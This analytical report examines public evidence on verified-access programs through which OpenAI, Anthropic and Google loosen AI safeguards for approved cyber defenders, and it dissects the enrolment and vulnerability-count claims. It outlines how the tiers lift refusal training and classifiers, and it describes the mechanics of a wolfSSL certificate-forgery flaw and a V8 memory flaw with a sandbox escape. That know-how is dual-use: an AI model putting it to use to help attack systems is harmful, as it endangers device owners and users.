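# Public evidence on the uptake and results of verified access to AI security models

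## What verified access is and what its results could be measured by

In a verified access program, an AI developer checks who a user is and then allows security work that its models otherwise block. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each started one in 2026. The programs' users are mostly companies defending their own systems, firms that test other companies' defences, and people who maintain open-source software. An approved user gets either a public model with fewer blocks or a restricted-release model, which the developer offers only to approved users.

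The blocks exist because finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or to attack through it. Such a flaw, called a vulnerability, lets an outsider do something the program's maker never intended, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. A patch is changed code that removes the flaw, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to repair the code or from someone planning a break-in.

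Developers have mostly chosen to block too much. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* the company admitted that it knew of no developer with safeguards both strong and precise enough for its most capable models. These blocks affect defenders, many of whom were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026). When a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about a worm that was attacking it, the tool blocked the request and gave a link to an application form.

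Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that scan the traffic and stop whatever looks risky. Access programs loosen one or both of these blocks. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the classifiers' blocks, and its upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's test of the difference on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests, the same model under Blue completed 2.0%, and the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%. Two users approved by OpenAI may therefore have very different tools. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with aggressive requests, so the 2.0% doesn't show how Blue handles code review or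 incident response.

*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on 50 simulated attack tasks with the model Claude Opus 5.5. Without approved access, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. In the lowest access tier, they stopped 46. In the middle tier, they stopped none, and the model finished 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

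### The programs

- 5 February 2026: OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave large technology companies and keepers of critical software a restricted-release model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
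- 14 April 2026: OpenAI added tiers to its program and put a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in the highest ones, as it set out in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).
- 16 April 2026: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with real-time classifiers. Professionals whose work the classifiers blocked could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program.
- 10 August 2026: OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
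- 2 September 2026: Google launched the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, described as a limited access program for governments and trusted partners.
- 6 October 2026: Anthropic rebuilt the Cyber Verification Program in three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the top one.
- 5 November 2026: OpenAI introduced a newer restricted-release model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It went first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported.

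Daybreak is a wider OpenAI project that came to include Trusted Access for Cyber. TechRadar, in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, described Trusted Access as the part that governs who may use the models. OpenAI's application form for organizations is now headed *Request Daybreak Access*.

*Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help page, describes three tiers of access. Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations and covers incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access is for organizations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. It adds exploit development, and Anthropic limits it to 75 users per organization. Specialized Access, with at most 25 users, is for teams that test things like power grids and flight operating systems, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.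 Every tier bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks, among other things.

Google's program is closest to the original Glasswing because it is for organizations and offers a restricted-release model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, inside CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws. Google had already reserved an earlier version of the model for governments and trusted partners in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants, and members may give access only to their own security staff and may not resell it.

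### From enrolment to a prevented attack

All these programs are meant to reduce successful attacks. Several steps separate approving a user from stopping an attack, and different people hold the records for each step.

| Step | What happens | Who can count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled | The developer approves a person or organization | The developer |
| Active | The approved user works with the model | The developer and the user |
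| Candidate finding | A model reports a possible vulnerability that no person has checked | The user |
| Validated finding | A reviewer confirms that the vulnerability is real | The user and the reviewer |
| Reported | The finder tells the software's maker | The finder and the maker |
| Fixed | The maker releases a patch | Anyone, if the maker publishes it |
| Fix installed | People who use the software update it | Each owner, and in part companies that scan the internet |
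| Attack prevented | An attack that would have succeeded fails or never starts | Nobody directly |

Enrolling does not immediately make someone an active user. On most of Anthropic's products, an administrator still has to assign access to a role or workspace after approval, and customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider get the model about five business days after approval. Enrollment counts can also leave out people who benefit, because OpenAI lets approved partners build Daybreak models into their own products and services, as it explained in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The developers are in a position to know how much use there is. Anthropic, for example, requires members to allow data retention so that it can watch for misuse, with an exception for some organizations.

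Much useful activity never produces a finding. For example, a hospital's security team may save days of work by using Defense Access to analyze a piece of malware, without discovering a vulnerability. The measures from the candidate finding onwards cover only the search for vulnerabilities, which is also the subject of most of the public evidence.

One flaw that did go most of the way is in wolfSSL, a compact open-source library that encrypts connections for routers, industrial controllers and other small devices. When such a device connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority the device trusts. The library checks the signature against a short fingerprint computed from the certificate's contents. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the flaw's entry in the company's disclosure ledger (its public list of the open-source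 vulnerabilities its models found), wolfSSL read the fingerprint method from the certificate and the signature-checking method from the authority's key, but never compared the two. If the certificate named a mismatched method, the library skipped the fingerprint and checked the signature against a value of zero, whatever the certificate contained. Anyone who knew the authority's public key could then compute a signature that passed, so an attacker able to redirect a device's traffic could pose as any server.

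Anthropic logged the flaw on 26 March 2026. Its security staff reviewed the model's report, which turned a candidate finding into a validated one, and sent the report to wolfSSL the same day. For large batches of candidates, developers publish a true-positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that reviewers confirmed as real. If reviewers check only a tenth of a batch and confirm 90% of those candidates, the number of real flaws in the rest is still unknown.

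Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), a record kept by Lutra Security, shows that wolfSSL reserved a number for the flaw on 30 March in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. wolfSSL released the patch in version 5.9.1 on 8 April and published the CVE the next day. Anthropic held back its own analysis until 2 June, 55 days after the patch. An outsider would have found nothing about the flaw in the CVE catalogue during the 13 days between report and patch. This delay accounts for some of the gap between what developers announce and what the public can look up.

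Severity is a rating of how serious a flaw is, from low to critical, usually on the ten-point CVSS scale. Anthropic's model and wolfSSL both classed this flaw as critical. OSV's entry *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists a score of 9.3, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-5194* also gives 9.1 under an older version of the scale. These scores don't measure how many devices are at risk. The flaw affects only devices whose owner or maker has switched on certain signature methods together, so many copies of wolfSSL may never have been vulnerable.

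No enrolled user found this flaw. Anthropic logged it twelve days before it announced Glasswing, and the ledger entry credits Claude and Anthropic's own staff. A May news item, logged in the database of the Luxembourg response centre CIRCL (2026), nevertheless listed it among the severe flaws Mythos Preview had found in a month. That describes the model fairly, but it is not evidence about an access program. Credits often don't show whether a flaw was found through such a program. For example, an April list of wolfSSL fixes published by Openwall (2026) credits other flaws to "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", but a reader cannot tell from this whether the firm was using restricted access. The CVE credit, an optional field for the finder in CVE records, has the same weakness.

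The patch then has to reach the devices. BeyondMachines, in *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices*, advised owners to ask their device's vendor for an update and warned that older devices may never get one. In OpenAI's main example in August, by contrast, the fix probably reached most users soon, because Chrome normally updates itself. OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and Google fixed it as CVE-2026-15903. That single fix had done more for users by the day of the announcement than the over 400 operating system kernel vulnerabilities OpenAI also reported, which it was still working to disclose and repair.

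A total from one step therefore gives little idea of the total at the next, and a later total can be larger than an earlier one. In November 2026, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, 217 of them marked as fixed in the ledger, and 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*). There were about twice as many CVEs as fixes, presumably because the counts come from separate records that nobody synchronizes.

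Prevented attacks leave no record. The closest substitute is a known-exploited list, a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have been seen using. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and VulnCheck each keep one. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of its 442 CVEs. The two that The Hacker News had named a month earlier were in other products, so the wolfSSL flaw seems not to have been exploited. The patch may have come in time, but it is also possible that no attacker would ever have noticed the flaw, or that someone has used it against a device nobody monitors.

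Measuring a program's effect requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. wolfSSL's own staff might have found the flaw a month later, or another researcher might have. Independently finding the same flaw is called rediscovery. Anthropic's entry rules make the baseline harder to estimate because a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recent CVE credit, and firms that qualify this way were already finding publishable flaws before they joined.

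Verified access can also do harm, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. The owner of an old router that will never get version 5.9.1 is arguably worse off now that the details are public. Net defensive benefit is the harm a program prevents minus the harm and cost it causes, and no developer has published a figure for it. Anthropic came closest to an overall judgment in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (8 October 2026), when it wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

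## Enrolment figures: how many people and organizations have access

Developers have published few figures on how many users they have approved. OpenAI's latest is in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, which reports "thousands of defenders" in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. Anthropic's latest count is from 2 June and covers only Project Glasswing. The company reported roughly 50 partners and announced about 150 more. Neither company explained how it counted.

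On 14 April OpenAI wrote that it was "scaling up" Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures were a target, not a count, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported them as a plan that depended on applicants passing the checks. By September OpenAI had beaten the target for teams, if a team means an approved organization or workspace. Whether it met the target for individuals is harder to judge, because the September figure doesn't separate people who verified themselves from staff whose employer got approval.

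Two days after setting the target, OpenAI named 17 companies in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Eight are banks or asset managers, including Citi, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. OpenAI wrote that the companies had "signed up to support these efforts", which does not necessarily mean that all of them were using a model. OpenAI also said it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate the model and its safeguards. In September, OpenAI promised in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the US for Daybreak Blue.

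OpenAI has not published the number of users of its most permissive models. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) mentioned "a smaller set of partners", and the news of GPT-6 Cyber in November was just as vague. Anthropic counted the organizations that were to get its strongest model, but its help page for the Cyber Verification Program gives no membership figures for any of the three tiers. According to the page, reviews for Red Team Access are running past their two-week target "because of high demand". A Reuters report, Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), also gives no total for the new top tier.

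| Date (2026) | Source | Published wording | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic | 11 named partners and "over 40 additional organizations" | Organizations with Mythos Preview |
| 14 April | OpenAI | "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams" | A target |
| 16 April | OpenAI | 17 names, introduced with "include" | Some of the participants |
| 7 May | OpenAI | "a smaller set of partners" | Users of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
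| 2 June | Anthropic | "roughly 50 initial partners" | Glasswing members with access |
| 2 June | Anthropic | "approximately 150 new organizations", based in "more than 15 countries" | Glasswing members still to pass security requirements |
| 10 August | OpenAI | 16 names, introduced with "such as" | Firms that may use the models in services for customers |
| 3 September | OpenAI | "Thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" | Daybreak users, all tiers together |
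| 3 September | OpenAI | "more than 35 partner products and partner-operated services" | Products, not users |
| 10 September | OpenAI | "every verified government entity will be approved" | Future approvals for Daybreak Blue |
| 7 October | Claims Journal | "a small group of organizations" | Anthropic's Specialized Access |
| 5 November | Shao | "a small handful" | First customers for GPT-6 Cyber |

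Several larger numbers in the same announcements are not enrolment figures. OpenAI's figure of 23 million is the number of US public-sector workers who may use its general government offer. Its figure of 40 states is the number of states that attendees at a meeting for utilities came from.

### What the wording allows

A workspace is a separate area in a customer's account, and one company can have several, so Daybreak includes at most 2,000 distinct organizations and possibly far fewer. "Thousands of defenders" means at least 2,000 people, and probably no more than 10,000, since a company with more would likely have written "tens of thousands". That would mean an average of one to five defenders per approved organization or workspace, which is very few for a program whose named participants include some of the world's largest banks. Either most of the 2,000 are small, or the large ones have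 given access to only a few of their staff.

For Glasswing, the April wording gives at least 52 organizations besides Anthropic, so "roughly 50" was fair. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened access to the new group, and Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) added the two groups together to get roughly 200. But Anthropic had written that each new organization would first have to meet its security requirements, so the number with working access on 2 June was somewhere between about 50 and about 200. Anthropic was still adding members by 21 August, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), so the total may now exceed 200.

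The October rules imply a rough limit on the number of people in Specialized Access, the new tier for Glasswing members. If 200 members each filled their 25 places, the tier would have 5,000 people. However, the cap applies to each customer account, and a company's Claude account and developer account count as two organizations with separate applications, so the limit would be 10,000 if every member had both approved. Actual use could be far below either figure. Members can also give the rest of their security staff Defense Access, which has no default limit, so the total number of people with some form of access has no upper bound.

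### Why the counts cannot be added up

The lists of Glasswing's launch partners, OpenAI's April participants and its August partners overlap heavily. Together they contain 44 names but only 34 different organizations. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are on all three. Smaller firms also join more than one program. Escape, a security company, announced that it had entered both Trusted Access for Cyber and the Cyber Verification Program within a month.

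Adding OpenAI's 2,000 to Glasswing's 200 would therefore count at least five organizations twice, assuming the five on both launch lists are still members, and possibly all 200. The total would also leave out everyone in the Cyber Verification Program who isn't a Glasswing member, and everyone in Google's Fairwind Program, for which Shao gave no membership figure.

Separate counts for each tier would include some organizations more than once, because Anthropic lets one organization hold several tiers and gives applicants for a higher tier the lower one while they wait. A combined total for Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red would also hide how differently the two handle advanced requests. The number of organizations in Red would be more useful than the total for both.

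### What the counts leave out

OpenAI said in September that the defenders "already use Daybreak", but it set no minimum level of use, so someone who tried the model once in March counts the same as a team that scans its code every night. None of the counts includes the amount of work done, such as the number of scans per month.

Anthropic also publishes no totals for refusals or removals, though it lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time. A refusal rate would help to show whether the checks keep out attackers or mostly turn away small firms with little documentation. Anthropic notes on its site that the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5, and a count of enrolled members would not have reflected that suspension.

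The counts can also include people who do no security work. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user in the organization, so a firm with 40 users, two of them security engineers, would have 40 people with Defense Access.

The larger omission is probably people who benefit without enrolling. They include customers of OpenAI's partners and users of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot prompt the model directly. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 65 open-source projects that get AI-assisted research and expert review, and their maintainers need no access of their own. These customers and maintainers could easily outnumber the enrolled users.

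The published enrolment figures include almost no information on the sector or size of participants. OpenAI mentions cybersecurity companies, defence organizations and law enforcement among its 2,000, and Anthropic lists the industries in its second Glasswing group, but neither gives a breakdown.

### Anonymous members

Anthropic named 11 of its first 50 or so partners and none of the next 150. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites unnamed sources who identified two of the newcomers, the cloud security firm Netskope and the data management firm Rubrik. SiliconANGLE relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Cloudflare and Mozilla, whose results with the model are public, bring the total to 17 names in a program of about 200. Other members have probably identified themselves elsewhere.

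There may be good reasons for this. A water utility that announces it is scanning its systems with Mythos also tells attackers that it may have unpatched flaws. But it prevents researchers from sampling members and asking what they did. Even Anthropic has an incomplete view, since its figures for partners' results come from a survey of a limited number of them, as Claims Journal noted.

The members who disclose their membership are often security vendors, for whom it is good advertising. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* promotes the company's own report as "the first public map" of how the industry uses the program, though the map can presumably cover only members who have gone public. The public evidence about governments and banks is also mostly second-hand. OpenAI listed the eight financial firms, and a newspaper reported the NATO and ENISA memberships.

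### Credits and unequal access

The developers have also published how much free or subsidized use they are offering, which gives some idea of the scale they expect. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organizations. At the price Anthropic set for use after the credits, $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written, $100 million would pay for reading four trillion tokens or writing 800 billion. Its later fund for open-source security has $35 million in credits.

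On 3 September, OpenAI promised $1 billion, ten times Glasswing's commitment, with priority for water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months, by early March 2027. The share for credits is unclear because OpenAI describes the sum once as subsidized access and elsewhere as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships. Organizations can register through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but registering guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

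These are amounts offered, at prices the developers set themselves, so they are weak evidence of uptake. The amount defenders have spent would be much stronger evidence, and OpenAI must have that figure because it deducts the credits.

The subsidies are partly a response to how the programs began. Anthropic chose Glasswing members whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. That rule was sensible with so few places, but it favoured large organizations. OpenAI's first named participants were mostly large banks and security firms, and its offer to community banks came almost five months later. Critical infrastructure operators have long lacked the money, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Credits solve only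 the lack of money.

Both companies now seem to accept this. OpenAI is starting a pilot with MS-ISAC, a body that shares security information among US state and local governments, to train an initial group of public-sector and water system staff. Anthropic will send engineers to work on site with infrastructure operators, citing "severe resource shortages" among defenders.

The entry rules also favour larger firms. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organization controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or a recent CVE credit needs at least two testers with offensive security certificates, a company registration at least a year old and evidence of recent client work. Location also affects access. OpenAI's $1 billion starts in the United States, and the US government helps review every application for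 Anthropic's top tier, including those from abroad.

In June Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would need the most advanced security models and tools, which means at least 200,000. If OpenAI's "thousands of defenders" were as many as 10,000 people, they would be 5% of that minimum.

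## Developers' totals of vulnerabilities found

Anthropic and OpenAI have published far larger totals for flaws than for users. Anthropic's highest is 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, which members of Project Glasswing found between April and July 2026. OpenAI's highest is over 500,000 fixed findings, from a code-scanning product that doesn't depend on a restricted-release model. Each company compiled its own figures, and neither has published the data behind them.

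### The first Glasswing total

On 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic announced that the program had found "more than ten thousand" vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It said that most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds. An average of 200 per partner would reach the total. Anthropic credits itself and its partners with the finds at the start of the announcement, but it credits only the partners in a later passage and in its June post on the program's expansion.

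Anthropic did not say whether people had confirmed these flaws or who had rated their severity. Who rated them matters because Mythos Preview tends to rate flaws too highly. In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software, reviewers agreed with a high or critical rating in only 62.4% of the cases they checked. If the partners also relied on the model's ratings, and it was equally accurate on their code, only about 6,200 of the ten thousand flaws would deserve a high or critical rating. This adjustment would not apply if the partners' own engineers rated the flaws.

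Anthropic also reported in the announcement that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A total of flaws found wouldn't include this benefit. It is one of the few claims that a program prevented harm, but Anthropic didn't name the bank.

### How 1,752 reviews became 3,900 vulnerabilities

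Anthropic published much more about the open-source scan, enough for a reader to recalculate its main estimate. Its staff ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 projects and got 23,019 candidate findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then reviewed 1,752 of the 6,202 by reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. They found that 1,587 were real, a true-positive rate of 90.6%. Of these, 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated, or 62.4% of all those reviewed, and the other 493 were less serious.

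Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates and concluded that the model was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" severe vulnerabilities in open-source code. The sum has two parts:

- Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094.
- They had not reviewed the other 4,450, and 62.4% of those is about 2,779.

These add up to 3,873. About 72% of the estimate consists of flaws that no reviewer had looked at, so the estimate is accurate only if reviewers would confirm the remaining candidates at the same rate as those already reviewed.

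That assumption would be safe if the firms had drawn their 1,752 candidates at random, because chance alone would then move the total by only about 120 in either direction. But Anthropic did not describe how it chose which candidates to review first, and that choice could change the total a lot.

| Share of the 4,450 unreviewed candidates that reviewers would confirm as severe | Resulting total |
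| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5,544 |
| 80% | 4,654 |
| 62.4% (Anthropic's assumption) | 3,873 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 20% | 1,984 |
| 0% | 1,094 |

A team that wants to protect users would sensibly start with the reports that look most dangerous and convincing. The remaining candidates would then contain a smaller share of real flaws, and 3,900 would be too high. But if the reviewers began with the best-known projects, whose code many people had already searched, the remaining candidates might contain a larger share, and 3,900 could be too low.

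Some of the confirmed flaws may not have been new, because Anthropic checks for an existing fix only after confirming that a flaw is real. Others may be duplicates. By November, VulnCheck had counted 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, 4.4% of all those it had reported. Removing the same share from the 3,873 would lower the total by about 170. However, the estimate leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers might have rated some of those higher.

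The figure of 1,094 is solid, and 3,900 is a reasonable guess, since reviewers have not finished checking the candidates. Later figures do not show whether the guess was right. In October Anthropic counted 5,500 verified open-source flaws of every severity since April. It already had 23,019 candidates in May, so reviewers had probably still not checked most of those.

### The October survey

The figure of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities comes from a survey of Glasswing partners, which Anthropic published when it rebuilt the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic added 5,500 from its own scanning. The Hacker News quoted Anthropic as writing that "more than 33,000" of these verified vulnerabilities "have so far been rated as critical- or high-severity".

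The reported total grew about thirteenfold between May and October, from 10,000 to 129,000, but the May total covered only severe flaws and the October total covers all of them. The total for severe flaws grew from 10,000 to 33,000, a little over threefold. Even this may overstate the growth, because the 33,000 seems to include Anthropic's own finds, although Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* attributes it to the partners alone. The words "so far" also leave open whether the other 100,000 or so flaws are minor or have not been rated yet.

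Anthropic has described the respondents only as a "subset" of partners. If 40 members answered, they found an average of 3,225 flaws each; if 150 answered, the average was 860. The higher average would suggest that a few very large software companies account for most of the total, while the lower one would suggest that finding hundreds of flaws is normal for any organization with access.

In the open-source scan, "verified" meant that a security firm or Anthropic's staff had reproduced the flaw. Anthropic published no definition for the flaws its partners reported, and a partner could reasonably have used the word for an engineer's reproduction, an automated test that crashed the program, or a ticket that a development team accepted. Partners may also have counted differently. One company might record a mistake that recurs in 40 files as one flaw, and another might record it as 40. Two partners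 that use the same library could each have reported the same flaw in it.

The survey is weakest on repairs. Fewer than half of the participating partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, according to Todd, and the published figures don't include a total number of fixes.

Anthropic argued that the totals were probably an undercount because so few partners had answered, and that "we expect the true impact to be at least five times higher". It did not define "impact". If it meant the totals themselves, the true figures would be at least 645,000 verified vulnerabilities (five times 129,000) and 165,000 severe ones (five times 33,000). It may instead have meant something looser that includes the months after July.

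The simplest way to arrive at five is to assume that a fifth of the members answered and that the others found just as much. The others may have found less, because about three quarters of the members joined in the June expansion and had at most two months before the survey period ended. Members with impressive results were also probably more willing to report them, although a bank or government agency might have found many vulnerabilities and preferred not to report them.

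The May total of 10,000 severe flaws in 45 days works out to about 220 a day. To reach 165,000 by the end of July, partners would have had to find about 2,200 a day for the next 70 days, ten times the earlier pace with four times as many members. If the May count covered only the first month, the pace would still have had to rise more than fivefold. Rapid improvement in the tools or a very incomplete May count could explain such a rise, but Anthropic offered neither explanation. Without the multiplier, the pace would have risen by about half, which is plausible. The multiplier is a guess with no published working and deserves much less weight than the 129,000, which is a sum of answers from organizations that looked at their own code.

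Outsiders can check very little of these totals. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that only the open-source part of the program can be measured from outside, because flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software do not appear on Anthropic's public list. The open-source flaws are about 4% of the combined October total.

### What OpenAI has counted

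OpenAI's largest totals come from Codex Security, a tool that reads a customer's code, reports likely vulnerabilities and proposes patches. On 22 June OpenAI reported that since March the tool had scanned over 30 million commits (saved changes to code) in more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool itself had judged over 500,000 to be fixed.

The two numbers for fixes have very different value as evidence. When a person marks a finding as fixed, someone has at least looked at it, though perhaps only to clear a list. OpenAI did not explain how its system decides that a finding is fixed. A finding could disappear because a developer repaired the flaw, because someone deleted the file, or because the flaw was never real and the next scan didn't report it again. OpenAI also did not publish the total number of findings or their severity, so outsiders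 cannot work out what share customers repaired. The graphic in its announcement nevertheless shows only the larger number, as "500K+ Fixed findings".

A patch can also fail to remove the flaw. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used verified access to have models from both companies repair six serious vulnerabilities under varying instructions. The Hacker News reported that, on average, 26.0% of the patches removed the flaw without changing how the program behaved, while 53.9% left it in place, added a new one or both. The researchers chose complex flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones. Some of the bad patches passed their tests without fixing the underlying cause, and an automatic check could easily count them as fixes.

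Codex Security is a general product, and its totals include no separate figure for users OpenAI had verified. Anthropic reported in its May announcement that customers had used Claude Security with the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Neither product's totals are results of verified access, though both products may do more for security than the restricted programs.

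The vulnerabilities that OpenAI credits GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding came from work by its own staff. The best documented are the V8 flaw that Google patched in mid-July and a second flaw that an attacker could combine with it. V8 speeds up a page by translating its code into machine instructions, and it saves time by leaving out safety checks that seem unnecessary. According to OpenAI, V8 wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If the page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could assume the position existed and let an attacker read or overwrite memory outside the list. The second flaw let the attacker escape the heap sandbox, a barrier meant to confine such damage to V8's own memory.

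OpenAI's researchers validated both flaws before reporting them. The announcement gives only a number and a description for the other finds: 400 or more kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user more power over the system, at least five flaws in a mobile operating system and three in a database. OpenAI did not state how many of these a person had confirmed.

In November OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Cyber. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the public model GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). These vulnerabilities were already known, so the figures measure skill at attack rather than discovery. The model also found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI reported that Mozilla, Firefox's maker,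 had classified them as high severity and begun to release fixes. The 81 are more reliable than the 400 kernel flaws because another organization judged them and had to repair them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) put the 81 and the 948 side by side in its summary, so a reader could easily add them by mistake.

| Date (2026) | Published total | Who found or fixed them | Model or product | Who confirmed them |
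| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May | More than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities | Glasswing partners, perhaps with Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Not published |
| 22 May | 1,094 severe open-source vulnerabilities | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Six outside firms, sometimes Anthropic |
| 22 May | Over 2,100 patched vulnerabilities | Customers | Claude Security, a general product | Not published |
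| 22 June | More than 70,000 fixed findings | Customers | Codex Security, a general product | Human reviewers |
| 22 June | Over 500,000 fixed findings | Customers | Codex Security, a general product | An automatic check |
| 10 August | Over 400 kernel vulnerabilities | OpenAI staff | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not published |
| 6 October | At least 129,000 vulnerabilities | Some Glasswing partners | Claude Mythos models | "Verified", without a definition |
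| 5 November | 81 severe Firefox vulnerabilities | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Mozilla |

OpenAI did not say in any of these announcements how many flaws its verified users had found with a restricted-release model. It published a testimonial from the security firm SpecterOps describing work finished in under a day that earlier models had not managed in weeks. Its open-source project Patch the Planet reported hundreds of possible issues and dozens of accepted patches after a first five-day sprint, but OpenAI pays that project's security researchers and supplies their tools. On a page promoting its Daybreak models, OpenAI lists the V8 flaws under "Real-world impact" and credits them to "OpenAI researchers" using Daybreak Red. The wording is accurate, but the flaws are evidence of what OpenAI's own researchers can do with the model, not of what customers have done with it.

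### Commercial interest and withheld data

Both companies have an obvious reason to publish large numbers. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access lets them sell their strongest security models while keeping control of them. It also gives them a say in which defenders get the best tools. The companies also present the totals alongside products they sell. Anthropic's May announcement reports ten thousand flaws and then the launch of Claude Security. OpenAI followed its Codex Security figures with "This is the scale at which patching must now happen" and news of an update to the product.

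Still, the numbers are more than advertising, because both companies published results that a company inventing them would have left out. Anthropic published the 62.4% as well as the more flattering 90.6%, and disclosed that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws it had reported to them. OpenAI disclosed that, on its own test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the cheaper public model.

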